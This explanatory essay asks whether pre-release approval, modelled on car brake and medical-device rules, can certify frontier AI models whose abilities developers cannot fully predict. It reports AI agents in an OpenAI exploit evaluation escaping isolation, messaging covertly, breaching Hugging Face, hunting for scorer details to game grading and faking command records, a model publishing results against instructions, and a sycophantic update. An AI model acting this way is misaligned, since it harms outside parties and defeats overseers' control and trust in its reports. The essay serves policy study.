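# When AI developers do not know what their own models can do: what testing and approval before release can certify

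## What does product regulation assume that a maker knows?

Product safety law sets the conditions under which a maker may sell something that could hurt people. Governments apply it to cars, medical devices and much else, and some researchers want a version of it for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes "approval regulation", modeled partly on aircraft certification and drug review, in which a developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it could market a model. Such proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. Whether such a scheme can work depends partly on how much the maker knows about the product when it applies for approval, which product law rarely has to spell out.

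### Three routes to market

Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell a product until an authority has approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a system for class III medical devices, the highest-risk class, under rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An applicant must already know its device in detail. FDA's *PMA Application Contents* requires a complete description of the device, with pictures, that covers each functional component, the properties that bear on the patient's condition, and the principles of operation. It also requires a full account of the clinical investigations. The principles of operation are probably the most demanding item, because a maker can only describe them if it knows why the device works.

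Under the EU (2018) regulation on motor vehicles, designs go through type approval, in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the requirements. The manufacturer sends one authority a folder of data, drawings and photographs, with "a complete set of information on the characteristics" of the type. Designated laboratories then test vehicles representative of the type. If the authority approves the type, the manufacturer issues a certificate for each car it builds, and the authority checks samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless another rule sets the interval. The authority may also demand documents, including documents on software, until it has "an appropriate level of understanding of the systems". One stated purpose of this power is to decide which tests to run, so the authority gains this understanding before testing.

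In the United States, carmakers certify that each vehicle meets government standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, of which there are more than 60. It does not approve cars before sale, but it buys certified new cars and tests them. A manufacturer may not certify a vehicle if, using "reasonable care", it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading (NHTSA, 2020). It need not run the official tests itself and can rely on simulations or engineering analysis, provided that these give it good grounds to expect a pass. This system involves less paperwork than the European one but depends more on the maker's knowledge, because simulating a product requires a working theory of it.

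### A braking test, step by step

The American rule for car brakes is *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the eCFR. The tester first wears in the brakes with 200 stops from 80 km/h. The main test takes place on a dry, nearly level track with a specified grip, and each run starts with the brakes between 65 and 100 °C. The tester brings the car to 100 km/h, shifts to neutral, and stops in the shortest distance achievable while pressing the pedal with no more than 500 newtons. The car passes if at least one of six stops takes 70 metres or less.

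The 70 metres come from a formula:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here S is the stopping distance in metres and V the speed in km/h, so 100 km/h gives 10 + 60 = 70. The squared term is the distance a car covers while it slows at a constant 6.43 metres per second squared. The linear term is the distance it covers at its initial speed in a little over a third of a second, roughly the delay while the brakes take hold. Because the physics is familiar, the regulator can apply the same formula to a car that cannot reach 100 km/h, which at 80 km/h must stop within 46.4 metres. The regulator does not rely on this formula at high speeds, which have a separate test with a slightly looser coefficient, 0.0067.

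Europe uses type approval for the same brakes, under UNECE's international rules on car braking, *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023). Although the legal routes differ a good deal, the European test from 100 km/h applies the same formula, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulations.

Much of Standard 135 deals with faulty brakes. The tester creates each fault on purpose, and the eCFR text sets a separate limit for each.

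| Condition | What the tester does | Longest permitted stop from 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works, brakes cold | Stops six times | 70 m |
| Engine off | Switches the engine off before each stop | 70 m |
| Antilock system fails | Disconnects its power | 85 m |
| Brakes hot | Slows the car 15 times from 120 km/h to half that speed, then stops | 89 m |
| Brake proportioning fails | Disables the device that divides braking between the wheels | 110 m |
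| One hydraulic circuit fails | Makes it leak or rupture | 168 m |
| Power assistance fails | Disconnects it and drains its reserve | 168 m |

Every row is there because somebody knew that cars have this part and how it breaks. A regulator can write such a test only when much about the product is already documented. The product has a specification, whether in the EU folder, the FDA description or the manufacturer's own files. It also has a stated use. Standard 135 covers braking in normal and emergency driving, and nobody has to ask what else the brakes might do. Engineers know the few main ways the product can fail. They chose to measure stopping distance, in metres from the first touch of the pedal, because they understand how it relates to the danger.

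Cars without pedals show how closely the tests depend on a familiar design. Standard 135 requires a foot control. Another standard, on stability control, requires a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, which is impossible in a car without one. When Google asked about such a car in 2016, NHTSA replied that a maker could not validly certify a vehicle the agency had no means of testing. In the 2020 notice, NHTSA withdrew that position and allowed a maker acting in good faith to certify anyway. On June 26, 2026, it published a proposal to amend the braking standard. According to NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, cars that no human will ever drive could omit the pedal but would have to meet the same stopping distances through alternative test procedures. The announcement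 says that the change covers whether such a car can physically stop when commanded, and that the agency is writing separate requirements for how automated cars perform in real driving.

Makers of ordinary products do not know everything about them either. The FDA may impose further requirements on a device after approving it, under the eCFR's *Postapproval Requirements*. The EU regulation requires an authority to refuse a vehicle type that presents a serious risk even if it meets every requirement, which implies that the requirements can miss serious risks. American regulators investigate defects and oversee recalls. Knowledge of drugs and aircraft is incomplete too. The maker who can fully describe its product is therefore an idealisation, but for car brakes it is close enough to the truth that six stops on a test track can give a buyer useful information.

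### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its responses depend on numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which start out more or less random and are then set by training.

In the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of existing text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1 percent and about 0.7 if it was 50 percent. The program works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the penalty, and makes those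 changes. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well. The text includes chess games, legal briefs, chemistry lectures and computer code. A model that has learned some chess predicts the next move better than one that has not, so a model can learn chess without the developer asking for it.

Later stages train the model to succeed at tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, programming exercises that a computer can check, or conversations that people rate. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring, but does not write the method the model uses to succeed or decide what else that method will be good for.

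Nobody writes a list of a model's abilities at any stage of its development. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer for policymakers, describes models as "grown, not built". It says that researchers have to infer what a model can do from its behaviour, and that they do not know how long the full list would be. Its examples come from the time of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but the basic procedure it describes is still in use. In one sense, a developer could provide a better specification than any carmaker, because it could give an official the exact value of every weight in the model. The official would still not know from that file whether the model could write a working computer virus.

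### What a model can do, and with what help

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find a security flaw in a certain program. The evaluator pastes in the code, asks once, and gets a page of general advice. Then the evaluator builds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can run the program, look at the result and try something else. The evaluator also raises the token budget, the amount of text that the model may read and write while working on the task, from ten thousand tokens to ten million. This time the model finds the flaw. (The numbers are invented, but the set-up is an ordinary one.)

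The second run used the same weights as the first but gave the model more help and more test-time compute, which is the computing used while a model works on a task. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The first run was a case of under-elicitation, a test result below what the model could achieve with a better set-up.

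A capability is what a model can do under some workable set-up, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is free to act in several ways. The braking proposal for driverless cars involves a similar distinction between whether the car can stop within 70 metres on command and whether it will brake for a pedestrian at dusk. A model that can find security flaws may never look for them unasked, and a test of the capability would not show whether it will.

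### Three kinds of ignorance

When people say that developers do not know what their models can do, they may mean that the developer did not predict an ability, did not measure how far it goes, or cannot explain how it works. These gaps can occur separately. For example, a developer may predict an ability and measure it carefully but still be unable to explain it. Any one of these gaps would weaken a type test, as the example of brakes shows.

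Product regulation assumes that a maker can predict which faults and conditions to test. The road tests in Standard 135 follow a fixed sequence of 24 steps, with faults and conditions drawn from what engineers already knew about brakes. A car that accelerated whenever the driver tapped the brake pedal three times within a second would pass, because no step includes that tapping. Its certificate would still be accurate about everything the tester had tried.

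Failure to measure a limit is harder to notice. The high-speed braking test depends on the car's top speed, which the eCFR text defines as the highest speed the car reaches when it accelerates as hard as it can for 3.2 kilometres from a standing start. A car with a top speed of 150 km/h takes the braking test at 80 percent of that, 120 km/h, while cars that can reach 200 km/h or more take it at 160. If the first car had a setting, unknown to everyone at the track, that let it reach 250 km/h, the tester would have checked its brakes at 120 km/h when the rule required 160. A manufacturer will complain if poor driving in the 70-metre test makes its car look worse than it is, but nobody present has a reason to object if poor driving in the top-speed run makes the car look slower than it is.

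A few measurements can stand for many situations when engineers can explain why a product works. Standard 135 requires a car to meet its limits at every air temperature from 0 to 40 °C, yet the tester makes the stops on one particular day. The EU regulation also lets a laboratory choose any value within a permitted range. Engineers accept this because they know how friction materials respond to heat and have no reason to expect a sudden failure at 31 degrees. They also know which features affect braking, such as the brake pads, and which don't, such as the paint, so they can tell whether the tested car is representative of the type. If the manufacturer could not explain why its brakes worked, the same six stops would still be good evidence about that car on that day. But the manufacturer could only hope that the result would hold at a different temperature, or for the next car off the line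 with a slightly different part.

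## When have unexpected abilities come to light, and who found them?

Developers have discovered unplanned abilities through their own tests, during an accident, and from customers after release. It is usually easy to establish who noticed an ability first and when, but harder to establish whether the developer already knew, because a company may have known about an ability without publishing anything. Impressive demonstrations may also be unrepresentative, since a published success may have followed many unreported failures. The most convincing evidence that a developer did not know is its own admission, especially one that makes it look bad.

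### Before release: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to offer it to the general public, mainly because the model was skilled at breaking into software. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model in these skills, and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

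An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Carlini and colleagues compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, on two tests. In the first, the models tried to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and Mozilla, its maker, had since fixed. In the second, they attacked about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the testers graded the worst crash on a five-step scale.

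| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Firefox: partial control only | not reported | 29 |
| Open-source projects: crashes at grades 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at grade 1, about 100 at grade 2 | 595 in all |
| Open-source projects: crashes at grades 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Open-source projects: complete control (grade 5) | 0 | 10 |

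The testers used a simple scaffold to search for new flaws. They put the model in a container with the program and its source code, gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Anthropic engineers with no security training left the model on a similar task overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

With 181 working exploits, the Firefox result can hardly be a fluke. The most striking single find, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was much rarer. It came out of a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. I would give a one-in-a-thousand success more weight here than in most fields, because each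 attempt costs about $20 and a crash shows at once whether it worked, so an attacker can keep trying.

It is less clear how much of this Anthropic already knew. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it would behave as intended) before letting staff use an early version widely on February 24. Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as the work of "the past month", so Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the model's hacking skills after its staff started using it.

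Carlini and colleagues also recall that a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. They offer this as a sign of how fast the new abilities appeared. It is weak evidence that Anthropic was surprised, because Anthropic was describing an older model and already had Mythos Preview in house. The absence of explicit training also does not show that nobody expected the result. Anthropic regularly ran its models on the open-source test, so it was watching for this kind of progress. It also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as a turning point.

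The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, confirmed part of the claim. It found that the model was a step up over earlier ones, in a field where performance was already rising fast. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

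In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-writing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI was much less sure about the ability to find flaws. Serious flaws reported at 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on them. In the curl code library, which several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

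Epoch AI also traced a disagreement about Mythos Preview partly to tests of different versions. Some people had concluded that the model was no better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5, relying partly on tests of an early version that was indeed close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. UK AISI found that it could complete one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. This matters for approving models by testing a sample, because evaluators could test a model with the right name and still get a result that did not apply to the version in use. European car testing requires the laboratory to have a vehicle representative of the type.

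Exploit-writing still counts as an ability that Anthropic did not design and whose extent it established only through testing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later confirmed that this ability had worried Anthropic most, particularly the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. The case for a sudden jump in flaw-finding is weaker. Perhaps most usefully, Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities, and that it was not confident it had found all such problems.

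### During testing: the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026, that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the breach happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task with tools, had its own isolated virtual computer. Most of the agents behind the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They got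 around the isolation, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and from July 11 to 13 broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained passwords and some private data.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that before seeing the evidence she had expected a few separate escapes. She found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week.

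Cotra had also assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already worked out how to derive any answer. Their reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers derived this way, and most agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to run experiments for the others. About 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Cotra studies these risks for a living, so her wrong guesses suggest that the behaviour would have surprised many people outside OpenAI too.

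The breach revealed a capability that the test was not designed to measure. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but it concluded that they could achieve far more by pooling their discoveries than any one of them could. In its technical report, OpenAI called the breach the first known case of an automated collective acting offensively without authorisation. A developer could therefore measure each agent's abilities correctly and still underestimate what a thousand communicating agents could do.

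The breach also showed that the models tended to break the rules when stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The tendency depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

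OpenAI was only partly ignorant of what the research model could do, because it had deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It believes the secret messaging came from this training, although it had not intended agents on unrelated tasks to find each other. Training may also have reinforced the habit of probing the surrounding systems, because some agents that did so earned higher scores.

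There had been warnings too. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and later that month a team inside OpenAI saw both the messaging and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the agents' activity knocked out the shared service on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

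Some employees had seen part of the behaviour well before the company understood it. That would matter for any certificate, because the person who signs it may never have spoken to the team that saw something odd in May. American carmakers must use reasonable care before they certify a vehicle, and a similar duty for AI developers would presumably require them to bring such reports together. OpenAI already had a system that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but had not applied it to the evaluation. The company later found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

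This is the best documented case. Hugging Face observed the attack as its target, independent investigators examined the transcripts, and the developer admitted things it would surely have preferred not to. The case shows that a developer failed to foresee what a large group of its agents, running with reduced safeguards, would do together. It is much weaker evidence about how the same models behave in the products OpenAI sells.

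### After release: what outsiders found

Chess is the usual historical example. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text rather than holding a conversation. OpenAI had not advertised any ability to play chess, but within days the programmer Grant Slatton reported that the model played well if the prompt looked like the written record of a game. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, tested it against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a decent club player, although it made an illegal move in 16 percent of games.

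Three months later, however, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mentioned in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that GPT-4's training text had included chess games, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. That was a different model, but somebody at the company had evidently selected chess games for quality, so it seems likely that OpenAI expected its models to learn some chess. The episode shows how much can depend on the format of a prompt, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI did not know about the ability.

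A developer may also know about a more serious problem and not disclose it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. In the meantime, OpenAI had celebrated the model's mathematical ability without mentioning the incident.

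Security researcher Sean Heelan provided a stronger example in May 2025, about a month after OpenAI released its model o3. He used o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. He gave the model selected code, with no scaffold or tools. His account is unusually helpful because he also reported the failures. When he tested o3 on a flaw he had already found himself, it succeeded in 8 of 100 runs with a small, relevant portion of the code and in 1 of 100 with a larger portion. The new flaw turned up among the reports from the runs with the larger portion.

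OpenAI had tested o3's cyber skills before release, mostly on hacking puzzles, and judged them to be below the "High" level in its own policy. It clearly knew that the model had some ability of this kind. There is no sign that it knew o3 could find this flaw, though it has not admitted that it didn't know. I would count the case as a discovery about how far a known ability went, though an expert had to choose the code and recognise the one good report among many bad ones.

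Epoch AI reports that, after the Mythos Preview announcement, the startup AISLE similarly claimed that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, some of the ability that seemed new in April was already publicly available. But recognising a flaw in a given piece of code may be much easier than finding it in a whole program, and AISLE's claim covers only recognition.

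Announcements of new abilities can be wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. The model had done a useful literature search but had not solved the problems itself.

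In January 2026, users of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the month before, did obtain a new proof for one of the problems, number 728. A second AI system helped by writing the proof in a form that a computer could check. The mathematician Terence Tao accepted that the AI systems had done this more or less on their own. He also warned that people publicise the successes and rarely the failures, and estimated the true success rate on such problems at one or two percent. The proof shows how far the model could get, but it is little evidence of an ability that OpenAI had not expected, because OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.2 as a tool for mathematical research from the start.

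None of these examples proves that outsiders found a kind of ability the developer had never considered. But the Linux flaw and the Erdős proof are evidence that outsiders can get a released model to do more than its developer has reported. They do not establish how much a better set-up can add, which requires controlled measurements.

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 involved a propensity rather than an ability. An update to the model, which then powered ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company later said its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured flattery.

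People already knew that language models could flatter users, but OpenAI had missed how often this model would do it. Such a tendency shows up quickly after release because millions of people encounter it in ordinary conversation. A rare ability to find flaws in the Linux kernel can go unnoticed for much longer because hardly anyone tries to use it and most attempts fail.

### Does a check before sale come too late?

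METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release is not enough. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company if thieves steal its weights, employees misuse it, or it pursues unintended goals, possibly even during training. A test just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened. METR adds that the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist and remains even if the company stops work on the model.

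The Hugging Face breach supports this argument because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. A rule requiring approval before sale might never have applied to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the situation was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were not even passengers. Mythos Preview did no comparable public damage, but Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks before it was announced. A thief who obtained the weights in that time could have attacked software with a tool that most defenders did not know existed.

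METR itself concedes that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, including crime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. Release gives vastly more people access to the model, some of them malicious, so a check at that point can still prevent a great deal of harm. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, saw what it could do, and kept it from the general public while selected defenders began work. Anthropic did this voluntarily, and its own safety policy did not require it. An approval rule could make that kind of decision compulsory.

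Another advantage of a check before sale is that it examines the product people will use. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured after the breach suggests that a research version can behave much worse than the same model with its commercial safeguards. A regulator could not find out how well those safeguards work by testing an early research version.

This reply justifies the check before sale only for harms that begin with the sale. METR wants developers to supplement that check with earlier tests, at the latest before widespread internal use, along with better forecasts, tighter security for the weights, closer monitoring of internal use and more openness. Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal release was a step in this direction, although it was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

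Earlier tests can also be hard to contain. OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of dangerous-capability evaluation that METR recommends. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had designed the test environment's controls around its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding was out of date, and the test meant to correct it relied on those same controls. To contain such a test safely, a developer needs a reasonable estimate of what the model can do before the test begins.

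## Can a developer predict a model's abilities before training it?

A developer planning a large model can forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text. It is much harder to forecast whether the model will be able to write exploits or pass a chemistry exam. Researchers have tried to forecast performance on such tasks from the forecasts of text prediction, with mixed results.

### Scaling laws

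The forecast of text prediction concerns the loss, which is the training penalty described earlier, averaged over the tokens of text that the model did not see in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion weights. They found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds weights, text or computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form of such a scaling law:

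L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computing used in training. The same form works for model size or quantity of text. L∞ is a floor, the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and α sets how fast it falls. Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor and estimated α at about 0.05 for computing. At that rate, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. The trend held while computing grew more than ten-million-fold.

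On logarithmic axes, the gap between the loss and the floor falls in a straight line. A developer can therefore train some models with little compute, draw a line through their results, and extend it to predict the loss of a model that would take a hundred times as much compute.

Developers have made expensive mistakes even with this forecast. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra computing should go into larger models and relatively little into more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on four times as much text as Gopher, a model with 280 billion. Both used the same amount of computing, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

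Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed how easily a researcher can miss a scaling law. They trained small models under many combinations of settings, such as the size of each change to the weights. They found no law with 4 combinations per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. They also warn that small errors compound when a researcher extends the curve to larger models. A company about to spend heavily on a training run can afford this work and has good reason to do it properly, so its forecast of the loss will probably be good.

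### What the average hides

Suppose one token in a thousand comes from records of chess games, and a new model gives the next move a probability of 50 percent where the old one gave it 1 percent. The penalty on those tokens falls from about 4.6 to 0.7, but the average over all text falls by only 0.004. A slight improvement in predicting commas could lower the average by as much, so a developer cannot tell from a forecast of the average which improvement will happen. The same is true of a large improvement in predicting text about exploiting software flaws, which is also a small part of the total.

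The forecast also covers only the first stage of training. Later stages, in which the model practises tasks, can change its abilities considerably. Lourie, Cho and colleagues point out that the difficulties of forecasting add up from one stage to the next.

The problem has a partial workaround. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding by other researchers that models trained on the same text to the same loss end up with the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. If that holds, a developer that has tested one model knows roughly what to expect from another with the same loss. But a frontier developer usually wants to reach a loss that none of its models has reached, so it has no earlier model to compare with.

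### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper argues that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and it collects dozens of examples. The small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights. In Google's LaMDA models, the same jump came at 68 billion.

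Developers can also correctly report that a model lacks an ability but misjudge what it would take to produce it. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, given one worked example, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google later got above chance with PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design as GPT-3.

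Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how the tests are scored. Many tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all be correct, and a model gets each step right with probability p, with independent mistakes, it completes the task with probability p^20.

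| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

As a model slowly improves from an average of 16 correct steps out of 20 to 19.8, an evaluator who counts only completed tasks sees it go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. Small tests exaggerate this change. If the model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, an evaluator who sets 100 such tasks has almost a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model lacks the ability.

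Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they still scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the small models got some right. They also reviewed the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring the exact answer and the other giving a point only if the model rated the correct option most likely.

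Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of their tasks and found that it was improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they added that this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would jump.

The reply shows that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. This is of limited help to forecasters, because Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves by rescoring answers from models that already existed. A forecaster has to know beforehand which task will matter, what its steps are and how to score them, and then measure those steps in smaller models. This is easy for addition, where each digit is a step. But there is no agreed list of steps for taking control of a web browser, and two exploits may do it in different ways.

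Small errors in the predicted accuracy per step also change these forecasts a lot. If a developer predicts 95 percent accuracy per step and is wrong by two points in either direction, the chance of completing all 20 steps could be anything from 23 to 54 percent. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. An agent that can run its code, notice a mistake and go back may do much better than the formula implies. For safety, the strict score is still often the right one, because the owner of a computer cares whether the attack worked.

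Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on two large multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp jumps under a similar measure, both during training and between models of different sizes. It also describes a theory that would reconcile the two sides, in which a model learns many small skills, each quite suddenly, and the average loss looks smooth because the jumps come at different times.

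Chance seems to play a part as well. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models with the same set-up but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. On some tasks, performance improved gradually with size under some seeds and suddenly under others. At a given size, the models could fall into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. A developer that trains its largest model only once will get one of these two outcomes, and the best possible forecast is the probability of each.

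*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that the choice of scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, and it makes forecasting difficult, because nobody can reliably tell in advance whether scoring will explain the next jump.

### How large are the errors?

Even a model's performance on ordinary exam questions is hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests to find out why. On a test of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer rose closely with the amount of computing used in training (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers compared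 that probability with the probabilities of the wrong options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40 percent of the questions. It was weaker still when they scored answers simply as right or wrong.

To forecast a larger model's score, a developer would need to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose the larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 20 percent but also raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 5 to 25 percent. It has learned something about the question, but it now gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

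Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often such forecasts could work by plotting performance against loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to read, or showed no trend. The results also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research team's models rose and fell while those of another's improved smoothly, although the teams shared much of their training text. The count depends on a single earlier study, and some trends may be missing simply because the range of models was too narrow, so the percentage could differ for other tasks or models. Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better methods could raise it.

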